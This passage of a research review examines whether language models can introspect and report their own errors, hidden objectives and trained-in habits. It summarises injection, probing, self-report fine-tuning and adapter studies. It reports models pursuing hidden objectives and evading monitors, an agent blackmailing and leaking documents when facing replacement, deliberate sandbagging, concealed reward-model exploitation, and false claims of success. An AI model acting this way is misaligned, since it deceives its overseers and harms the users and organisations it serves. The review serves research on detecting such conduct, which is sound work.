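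Across all the questions, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. Only Gemma's own states did slightly better on factual questions. But Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may just have been more informative in general.

The researchers suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so if Gemma's states contain a private sign that Gemma has found the answer, that sign will usually predict Llama's success as well. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because one model's success would always mean the other's failure, and a probe could have learned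 to reverse the outside model's signal.

On these contested questions, a model's own states gave the better prediction in all nine combinations of model and factual collection. The paper puts the advantage at about 5%, which is the share of the outside probe's shortfall from a perfect score that the model's own probe makes up:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{own} - \text{AUC}_{outside}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{outside}}$$

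When the analysis also used a larger Qwen model, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8% of the gap between the outside probe's AUC and a perfect 1.0. This implies an AUC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. These figures are averages over the network's layers; at the best layer, the advantage was 0.081. Gemma's states did contain information that the other models' states lacked, but a typical probe on them ranked the contested questions only slightly better than chance.

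Even this result may make the model's own probe look better than it is. An outside probe has learned to treat signs of Gemma's success as signs of Llama's, and on the contested questions those signs lead it to the wrong prediction. However, that handicap would itself suggest that Gemma's states contain private information about Gemma's answers.

There was no such advantage in mathematics, and on GSM1K the outside probes mostly did better. This is probably because success at a calculation depends mainly on the problem, which is available to every model, while success at recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored. Consistent with this explanation, the advantage on facts appeared only between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network. Much of what the probes detected was the model's familiarity with the subject. When the researchers reduced the factual questions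 to their names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their performance above chance.

### Concept injection

To check a report against an internal state, an experimenter has to know what the state is, and Lindsey's solution was to put it there. For a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the activations of one of Anthropic's Claude models when the prompt asked about bread, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers $\mathbf{v}$ that represents the concept. Lindsey then added it, with strength $\alpha$, to the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer while the model worked on a different prompt:

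$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

This prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently and claimed to detect a thought before naming the right concept. If the order didn't matter, a model could start writing about bread and then infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

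Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. No released Claude model in the test, including Opus 4.1, raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey searched for the best settings, so 20% is closer to this model's maximum than to its average. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so the figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for current models.

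In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept of oceans, and the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made the text incoherent. Results also depended on the training that followed pretraining. Models that had only been pretrained raised so many false alarms that they had no net success, and the same was true of some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests.

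Lindsey tested whether injections simply push a model towards answering "yes" by injecting the same concepts during unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The rate of "yes" did not rise. But when the prompt left out the explanation and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, and only 2 of 50 answers appeared to reflect the injected concept. A model that has not been told what to look for would therefore be unlikely to give a useful report.

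Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to error reporting. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread earlier in the conversation, the model more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the concept after the word had appeared did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, not only on whether the word fitted the text.

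### Introspection or a general alarm?

Singh and colleagues re-examined earlier experiments in which models seemed to report their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a model sentences describing good and bad deeds, computed a label for each sentence from the model's hidden states, and showed the model some labelled examples. The model could then predict the labels of new sentences. But a model may be able to learn such labels from the text of the examples alone, for instance if the labels separate kind acts from cruel ones.

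To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the good and bad labels before training the probe that labeled each sentence. The new labels still corresponded to a definite pattern in the hidden states but no longer to a meaning in the text, and the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues had also used labels from the main directions in which the hidden states vary. On those labels, a simple classifier given only the input's word representations, before the network had processed them, matched or beat the models.

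A second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), used prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as one that gives Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict how strongly its hidden states represented each competing belief, on a three-level scale. Llama 3-70B and Gemma 3-27B were right 42% to 54% of the time. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% to 57% of the time.

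These controls show that the models could have succeeded without privileged access, but they do not show that the models lack it, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A defender could add that the shuffled labels make the test unusually hard, since a model might be able to report meaningful states but not an arbitrary pattern.

Ji-An and colleagues also claimed that models can control their hidden states. Aoki and colleagues tested this claim while trying to rule out a similar shortcut. They had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave each repetition a score computed from the hidden state, without explaining the score. Because the text never changed, a model could raise its score only by changing its hidden state. In the main example, the scored feature rose about equally whether the feedback rewarded it, penalised it or was random. Effects in some other settings were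 significant but small and inconsistent.

Concept injection avoids the problem with the earlier reports, because the prompt gives no clue to what the researcher has added. Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added a third condition in which the prompt pressed a concept on the model with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a word, while its activations were left alone. Llama-3.1-70B, told that all three kinds of trial could occur, gave these answers in one version of the test:

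| Actual trial | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model answered "nothing" much less often after an injection, so it had detected something, but it split its other answers almost evenly between the right explanation and the wrong one. Gemma-3-27B, which could only answer "injection" or "nothing", reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with an injection and in 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt.

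Lindsey could reply in several ways. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, whose activations are inaccessible outside Anthropic. In another of Lindsey's experiments, those models could often copy a sentence and also name a concept that Lindsey had injected while they processed it, so they did not simply confuse the injected concept with the sentence. Singh and colleagues also concede that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what had caused them, and that passing their test would not prove second-order computation.

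Studying a model's internals may eventually settle more than further questioning can. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it locates it. This supports a causal link between the altered state and the report, although a simple anomaly detector would have such components too. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components that detect anomalies also help models report signals from their ordinary processing. If this holds more widely, injection tests may be less artificial than they seem. However, the models in that study were specially trained, and the results don't show whether models without that training have privileged access to their own states.

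### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama detected 4.3% to 31.7% and named the right concept in 0.7% to 12.9%. These rates exclude incoherent answers. Neither model raised a false alarm, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

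When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. This suggests that the model detected an anomaly and then filled in a likely word, much as people sometimes invent explanations for their own behaviour.

Further experiments separated detection from identification. In one, the researchers put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, as though the model had said it. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct identification from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. In another, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Correct guesses also came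 later in the answer than wrong ones. A continuing injection seems to steer the model's text gradually towards the concept, so the model need not have recognised the concept when it detected the injection.

Some of the apparent detections probably reflected a general tendency to say "yes". At many layers, the models said "yes" just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Even at a setting where this problem was small, an injected Qwen said "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection to itself more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models have some ability to introspect. But Lindsey's check with unrelated questions may not rule out a tendency to say "yes", because the tendency can depend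 on how closely a question resembles the test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also treats this tendency as a confound in yes-or-no tests of injection.

A model's denial can also be misleading. In injection trials where the models answered "no", Lederman and Mahowald estimated how strongly each layer favoured "yes" over "no". In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but it fell near the end of the network. Something in the last layers suppressed a signal that could have produced a correct report.

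*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap with an injected "pain" state. The state changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable where the model formed its answer, and after training the model could name it without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. In terms of the four conditions for a useful report, these models had a trace and could learn to use it, but they rarely reported it without training.

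### Reporting learned decision weights

The best-controlled positive result concerns lasting preferences. Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose between pairs of options such as condominiums or holidays. Singh and colleagues, who call it the most carefully controlled result of its kind, describe the design in detail. Each of 100 hypothetical buyers had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. In a simple form of such a rule, the buyer prefers option A to option B if

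$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,(a_i - b_i) > 0$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two options' values for it. The models saw thousands of example choices but never the weights themselves.

Plunkett and colleagues first used new choices to estimate the weights the models were applying. These closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the estimated weights, so they accounted for 25% to 30% of the variation. Common sense about what buyers want could not explain this, because the weights were random. The original models, which had not learned the weights, gave answers almost unrelated to them (0.10 and −0.01).

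A second round of fine-tuning, on examples of accurate reports, raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choices that the examples did not cover. Reports also improved for preferences that nobody had deliberately trained into the models, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. These gains are one reason for interest in introspection adapters, which are add-ons that train a model to describe what it has learned.

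These figures don't establish that the models examined their own decisions. Fine-tuning may have taught them the choices and, separately, a fact about themselves, such as "this buyer cares most about ceiling height". They could then recall that fact without examining the process that makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The models' reports also improved for preferences that the fine-tuning did not instil, which is some evidence against the narrower explanation that fine-tuning taught them the facts they reported. But they could have stored facts about those preferences during earlier training.

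Telling the two apart would require looking inside the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate answers alone often cannot establish introspection, and calls for evidence that the behaviour and the report share a causal process. Training on accurate reports does not remove the difficulty; *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) points to work suggesting that trained reports may rely on signals that merely accompany the state being reported.

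A self-report based on a stored fact might be good enough for finding bias. If a model reported giving heavy weight to an applicant's religion, a bank would want to know, however the model had arrived at the report. But Plunkett and colleagues tested attributes like floor area, which a model has no particular reason to leave out of a report. The experimenters could also work out the weights more accurately than the model reported them, by watching enough choices. A self-report is most valuable when an outsider cannot do that, or has not thought to look at the attribute.

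### Unusual states and mistakes

A model can detect an injection because something foreign has entered an otherwise normal computation, but a mistake may leave nothing foreign to detect. *Masked by Consensus* cites work by Chi and colleagues (2025), which found that when models gave false answers because they retrieved the wrong knowledge, their internal states could not be distinguished from those behind correct answers. Even a perfect detector of unusual states would miss such errors, and it might wrongly flag a correct answer to a strangely worded question.

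Models can also find many mistakes without introspection. A model that offers 5 × 7 + 2 + 3 as a way to make 41 can discover the error by doing the arithmetic, and so can anyone else. Privileged access to its own states would help a model most where the text gives nothing to check, for example in telling whether it remembered a date or guessed it. *Masked by Consensus* found a small advantage in this kind of case.

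The question in Lindsey's experiment with the inserted word was whether the model had meant to write the word, which is different from whether the word was correct, since a model can intend to write a date that is wrong. The experiment still looks the most like an error report, because the model says it did not mean to write part of its answer.

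## Training experiments: teaching models to admit failures

Some models in these laboratory tests could report an internal state only after researchers trained them to, which suggests that training can make models inclined to report when they previously were not. Researchers have trained models to admit factual errors, to flag their own misbehaviour as it happens, and to describe habits they acquired in earlier training. In each case, the models reported far more often. It is less clear how many of the new reports are false, and whether the habit of reporting survives later training that rewards something else.

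### From factual errors to hidden objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, asked whether a model that learns to admit small mistakes will also admit something more serious. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write 385 school-level questions, then made two short conversations from each, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant honestly says yes or no. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations and called the method self-report fine-tuning. The training covered both of the assistant's turns, so the model learned to give some wrong answers as well as to admit them.

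The tests were very different from this training. In each of four long tasks, the researchers used the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's messages) to give the model a hidden objective alongside the user's request and tell it to keep that objective confidential. In one task, the model had to book flights for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. In another, it had to plan a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address. After 20 to 150 turns, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They asked the same question after control runs in which it had none.

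They scored the answers with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective, so its F1 score was 0. After fine-tuning, its average F1 score over the four tasks was 0.98, and it falsely admitted an objective in at most 1% of control cases. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before fine-tuning.

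The fine-tuned model still carried out its hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as before. Its admissions reflected what the prompt had told it to do, not what it had done. Models completed the hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, but the fine-tuned model admitted to having one almost every time. The objective was in plain text in the system prompt, where anyone with access could have read it, so the experiment tests the model's disposition to report it.

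The effect seems to depend little on privileged access. Li and colleagues showed the fine-tuned model records of tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, and questioned it as though it had done the work. Detection was only slightly worse, but the model recovered fewer details, and an innocent cover story in the prompt misled it more easily.

Disobedience could also explain the admissions. The system prompt had ordered the model to keep quiet, so a model that follows system prompts less faithfully will confess more, whether or not it has become more honest. Fine-tuning did reduce obedience to the system prompt, from 72% to 61%, in a separate test where the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause. An 11-point drop looks too small to explain a change from no admissions to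 nearly all, but only a test in which the model can be honest without disobeying could settle the question.

Two variations on the training data help explain what the model learned. In one, the researchers trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the wrong answers as text it was not trained to produce. Detection then fell sharply on two tasks, and follow-up questions recovered no details on any of the tasks. Training the model to admit errors it had not been trained to make did not make it much more forthcoming.

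For the other variation, the researchers chose hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong every time, usually with the same answer, which suggests it believed that answer. Training it to call these answers false, which they were, mostly removed the benefit, while training it to call them true restored much of it. The training seems to have helped by teaching the model to say what it believes, which admissions that contradict its beliefs do not teach. This limits the method's use for ordinary errors, because many of the real mistakes a developer might collect and train a model to confess would be answers the model believes are right.

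### Reporting misbehaviour as it happens

Models trained with self-report fine-tuning admit failures only when asked. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) instead trained agents to call a tool named `report_scheming()` while misbehaving. Their post on OpenAI's alignment blog contrasts this with "confessions", a reinforcement learning method that trains models to make admissions after the task and rewards those admissions independently of the main answer.

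To make the training data, the researchers ran agents in 45 artificial environments, instructing them to pursue a hidden side task while doing the user's job. A labeller who knew the full assignment identified every action that served the side task, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool beside each one. After filtering, they had about 400 pairs of contrasting runs per model, which they used to fine-tune GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

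The 15 test environments came from three existing benchmarks and covered programming, system administration and simulated office work. A typical test run was about twice as long as a training run. The main measure was the share of runs in which the agent completed the side task and nothing caught it:

$$P(\text{undetected success}) = P(\text{success}) \times P(\text{undetected} \mid \text{success})$$

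| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

This measure would also fall if training made the agents worse at misbehaving or less likely to try. Lee and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 completed its side tasks about as often as before training, which implies that it flagged about nine in ten of its successes. On harmless runs, the agents almost never called the tool. A second copy of GPT-4.1, working as a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate, caught fewer attacks overall than self-reporting did and missed 38% to 46% of those the agents reported.

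The researchers also tried training GPT-4.1 to ignore hidden side tasks, but this reduced its compliance with harmless instructions of a similar form from 97% to 4%. Training it to add one narrow action left the misbehaviour in place but did much less damage to the rest of its behaviour.

In all the training examples, the model was told to misbehave, but developers worry more about agents that misbehave without being told to. Lee and colleagues therefore put GPT-4.1 in charge of a simulated company inbox, where it learned that an executive wanted to replace it. Its prompt gave it a general goal but no instruction to do harm. Some runs ended in blackmail or leaked documents, and the trained model tended to call the reporting tool in these runs too. It did so more reliably when it had been trained on more pairs.

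The reports weakened under adversarial prompting, as did every other single defence the researchers tested. The training examples marked actions that served a secret goal, and the tests scored the same kind of action. An agent that skips 46 files and then says it has read them all may have no secret goal, so these results do not show whether it would report the omission, even without adversarial prompting.

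### Describing habits learned in training

Unlike a hidden objective in a prompt, the habits a model acquires during fine-tuning may not be written down anywhere, especially if its developer did not intend them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe these habits. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model without changing the original ones.

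The researchers started from a base model $M$, which in most experiments was Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They first made 682 variants of it, each with a known habit $b_i$, across eight categories. One variant played down fire risks, another always chose the cheapest home, and another introduced new errors when asked to correct spelling. Each variant consists of the base model plus its own adapter, $\Delta_i$, which produces the habit.

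They then trained one further adapter, $A$, on all the variants together. At each step, they attached $A$ to several variants, put a general question such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics, and adjusted $A$ to make the correct description more likely. With $x$ for the question and $y$ for the correct description, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

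where $\oplus$ means attaching an adapter and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over variants and questions. Only $A$ changes during this stage. Since the same $A$ has to work on a variant that plays down fire risks and on one that picks cheap homes, it cannot succeed by memorising one description. It has to make each variant express something that is already in that variant's weights. In a last stage, another language model scored the adapter's reports on variants it had not seen, and the researchers trained $A$ to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

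Most of the information seems to have been in the model before the adapter was added. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, adding a single fixed list of numbers at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and an addition that simple can hardly contain descriptions of hundreds of habits. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter draws out a latent ability, but they do not claim that it produces introspection in the strict sense.

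### Success on AuditBench

The main test was *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing ways of finding hidden habits. It covers 14 habits, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Its creators trained each habit into models in two ways, using either example conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways, which made four combinations for each habit and 56 models in total.

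An investigating agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then questions each model and submits ten guesses about the model's habit. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when ordinary conversation was its only method. Shenoy and colleagues found that it succeeded in 59% when it could also attach their adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internal activity.

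The lead may be smaller than that. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves reported 58.0% for a tool in which a second model writes many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. If that is the right comparison, the adapter is ahead by only one percentage point. The scoring is also lenient for every tool, because a run can count as successful even with nine wrong guesses.

Among the 56 models, those trained on documents describing their habit reported it more readily than those trained on examples of it. This fits the suspicion, raised by Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, that some self-reports only repeat a stored description. A habit that arises by accident in ordinary training will usually come without a description, so the models trained on examples are probably the better guide to such habits. Shenoy and colleagues also trained their adapter on variants made from examples,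 and for some categories they removed answers that explicitly mentioned the habit.

### Many symptoms and no cause

A harder test of the adapter used a more elaborate model. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a program that scores its answers and makes systematic errors. In earlier work, researchers had trained the model used in this test to exploit 52 such errors and to hide that it was doing so. All 52 habits had the same purpose, to get high scores from the reward model.

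Shenoy and colleagues asked this model 100 general questions. It admitted 2 of the 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it. The model had not been trained directly on one of those 16, but had picked it up by generalising from the other habits. It never admitted that it was trying to please the reward model, so an auditor would still have had to work out what connected the habits.

The adapter's own training may explain this, since each variant had one main habit and a short description to match. That training never rewarded explaining why a model had several habits at once. The same pattern appeared in nine models trained with other researchers' methods to comply with harmful requests in cipher. For seven of the nine, at least one report identified the loss of refusals, but no report mentioned the cipher.

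### Reports of habits a model does not have

The adapter's most serious weakness is false reports. In their summary of the work, Shenoy and colleagues say that when they attach it to a model with no specially trained habit, the adapter tends to describe habits from its own training set. The problem is especially bad with the original base model, where many of the reported habits are made up in this way.

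The UK AI Security Institute had made two models that sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, for an exercise in which ten detection methods failed. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' responses described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. The difference is a real signal where earlier methods had found none, although the reports got the circumstances of the sandbagging wrong.

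A single response of this kind is nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose that one model in 20 sandbags and an auditor asks each model once. By the formula for precision, a report of sandbagging would be right about 10% of the time:

$$\frac{0.33 \times 0.05}{0.33 \times 0.05 + 0.158 \times 0.95} \approx 0.10$$

Asking the same model a hundred times helps, because that is enough to distinguish a rate of 33% from one of 16%. But the auditor must then establish the normal rate for harmless models of the same type, separately for each behavior being tested.

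The adapter's reports also depend partly on the examples it was trained on. When its training included a category of harmless, helpful variants, its average rate of correct reports on harmful AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the many harmless examples taught it not to predict anything harmful. A developer can therefore make such reports more or less alarming by choosing different training examples for the adapter, without changing the model being examined.

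*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a method that trains the reporting ability separately for each model. It roughly halves the rate of invented reports and gives some signal in every setting the researchers tried, including those where the general adapter gives none. However, it needs the model's training data, or similar data, so it suits a company checking its own model better than an outsider checking someone else's.

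### When training does not reward the report

Each of these methods either trains a model to report its failures or adds an attachment that produces the reports. A developer may later train the same model for something else, such as solving mathematics problems. Feng and colleagues studied what happens to the trained reporting when the new reward does not depend on it.

The researchers began with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of the arithmetic puzzles described earlier. In 865 examples the model solves the puzzle, and in the other 135 it gives up and says so. They then applied 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. They ran this second stage 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the puzzles and the random choices the model makes while writing.

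The 20 models were about equally good at the puzzles, solving between 34% and 49% of the test set, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The standard deviation of the disclosure rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. A model's solve rate did not predict how many of its failures it would admit.

The starting model admitted 68% of its failures. After reinforcement learning, the 20 trained models admitted 63% on average, with ten above the starting model's rate and ten below it. When models did not admit a failure, they either said nothing about it or falsely claimed success. In one run, the target was 10, and the model announced success before submitting 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which equals 15. Models made such false claims in 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

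Some of the spread comes from how the researchers counted admissions. Their main detector searched for set phrases such as "unable to find", so a model that had drifted to other wording would seem to admit fewer failures than it did. With the broadest set of detectors, the standard deviation fell from 0.185 to 0.113, so wording accounts for a fair part of the variation but not most of it. The choice of test puzzles doesn't explain the spread. The researchers had picked 20 puzzles on which the starting model failed and said so, but the range was just as wide on 80 others.

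### Rounding errors and restarts

Two further tests were designed to find where runs diverge. Computers round most fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Training a network involves an enormous number of such sums.

Feng and colleagues fixed the random seed and changed only how the computer grouped the 32 answers it processed at each step, for instance all at once or in eight groups of four. The grouping can affect the result only because the computer rounds its arithmetic. Six groupings led to disclosure rates between 19% and 85%, while solve rates stayed between 33% and 46%. When they repeated one grouping, they got the identical model in all five attempts, so the grouping had caused the differences.

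For the restart test, they saved the complete state of a training run at step 150, restored it ten times, and let only the later random choices differ. The ten copies finished at step 300 with disclosure rates between 11% and 88%. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and a typical test had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Even so, it shows that a model that looks reliable halfway through training can finish with almost any disclosure rate.

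The differences between runs probably come from feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has written. A tiny rounding difference can change a word in an answer, the model then learns from that slightly different answer, and its later answers differ more. The reward pushes the solve rate back towards the same level in every run, but it doesn't correct differences in how often the model admits a failure.

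### A phrase with no meaning

If this explanation is right, the same instability should appear with a phrase unrelated to failure or honesty. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding "Thanks for the question" to a random half of the training examples, so that nothing in a puzzle indicated whether the phrase belonged there. After reinforcement learning, some models never used the phrase and others used it in 90% of their answers.

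They then ended each puzzle with a marker, A or B, and fine-tuned the model to use the phrase after A and leave it out after B. The reward in later training again ignored the phrase, but all 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300. A clear rule in the fine-tuning was enough to make the behaviour stable.

Admitting failure falls between the two cases. The rule is clear enough (admit failure if the puzzle is unsolved), but no marker shows that an attempt has failed, so the model has to work that out from its own arithmetic. The meaning of the sentence may still play some part. When the researchers trained models to end failed attempts with an irrelevant sentence about a copper kettle, the rate ranged from 59% to 94%, varying less than the rates for most of the admissions. But the rate for a line about red roses ranged from 10% to 91%. These mixed results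 give little reason to think that models drop admissions because admissions are embarrassing.

### Holding a model near its starting point

Feng and colleagues found that directly rewarding a model for admitting failures could increase or restore reporting, as long as the model still reported now and then. The reward did not work in a programming task where the model had stopped reporting altogether, because there were no reports to reinforce.

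Their alternative needs no definition of a good report. It penalises the model for moving away from its starting version on answers that are properly formatted but wrong. For each piece of text in such an answer, let $r$ be the logarithm of the probability the starting model gave it, divided by the probability the current model gives it. The penalty is proportional to

$$e^{r} - r - 1$$

This expression is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the starting model gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.25, then $r$ is 0.69 and the expression equals 0.31. Correct answers carry no penalty, so training can still change whatever leads to success.

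In 20 runs with the small Qwen model, the penalty cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 0.189 to 0.089 and lowered the solve rate by 6 percentage points. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, the spread fell by 70% and the solve rate by 8 points. The penalty reduced the spread partly by slowing learning. Among models with equal solve rates, the unpenalised ones had a standard deviation of 0.139, so the penalty also had a clear effect of its own.

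The trade-off between steady reporting and better puzzle-solving may be hard to avoid. Penalising only the text around the admission had no measurable effect, while penalising only the failed reasoning before it worked about as well as the full penalty. That reasoning has to change for the model to get better at the puzzles, but keeping the reporting steady requires leaving it unchanged.

The penalty preserves the starting model's behaviour, good or bad. It left average disclosure in the small model roughly unchanged, and it would not help a model that had never learned to admit failure. Feng and colleagues also cite a preliminary finding that penalties of this general type can make a model's chain of thought a less faithful account of its behaviour in some programming tasks.

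### Do small models predict large ones?

Feng and colleagues repeated the puzzle experiment on models of several sizes, without the penalty:

| Model | Runs | Failures admitted | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% |

Disclosure rates still vary in the two larger models, but their solve rates also vary a great deal, which weakens the original contrast between steady problem-solving and unsteady reporting. The 32-billion-weight model was also instructed in its prompt to report failures, rather than fine-tuned to do so, and a more careful reading of its answers put its disclosure rates between 17% and 100%. Its results are evidence that disclosure can be unsteady in a larger model, but they do not measure how this changes with scale.

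The penalty worked better in the 7-billion-weight model. Average disclosure rose from 52% to 84% of failures, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14%, and the solve rate rose by 7 points. Larger models might therefore avoid the small model's trade-off, though Feng and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion from a single model and task.

Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4 showed no comparable instability across three runs each, and Phi-4 admitted its failures at a uniformly high rate. Three runs could easily miss a wide range, but these results are evidence against the instability being general. Longer training had no consistent effect either. By step 600, three runs of the small Qwen model had almost stopped using the standard admissions, while five runs of the 7-billion-weight model used them at rates from 0% to 92%.

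The results for introspection adapters are more encouraging about model size. On habits similar to those in training, the rate of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion, while the same models without an adapter stayed below 10%. If larger models hold more information about their own habits that training can draw out, these methods should work better as models improve. On AuditBench, though, the 14-billion-weight model was correct only about 10% of the time, and adding more kinds of training example stopped helping after five.

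None of the four experiments used a frontier model from 2026. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 are large but old, and Feng and colleagues' puzzles are far simpler than the work people now give to agents. Commercial training may also reward honest reports directly, which should make them more consistent. But training a large model is expensive, and a developer may do it only once. Li and colleagues, for example, report fine-tuning GPT-4.1 with a single random seed. Unless the developer measures disclosure directly, it cannot tell whether a model with a good solve rate admits 90% of its failures or 26%.

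## Psychology experiments: how well people report their own biases

People and language models can usually give a reason for a decision, such as rejecting a job applicant or a loan application. Psychologists test whether people's reasons are accurate by varying a factor that affects a decision and then asking people what affected it. They have found that people describe openly stated considerations quite well but often miss influences they would not expect to matter.

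### Invented reasons

In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked around the room, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had already found didn't help. Everyone in this group credited the twirling and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

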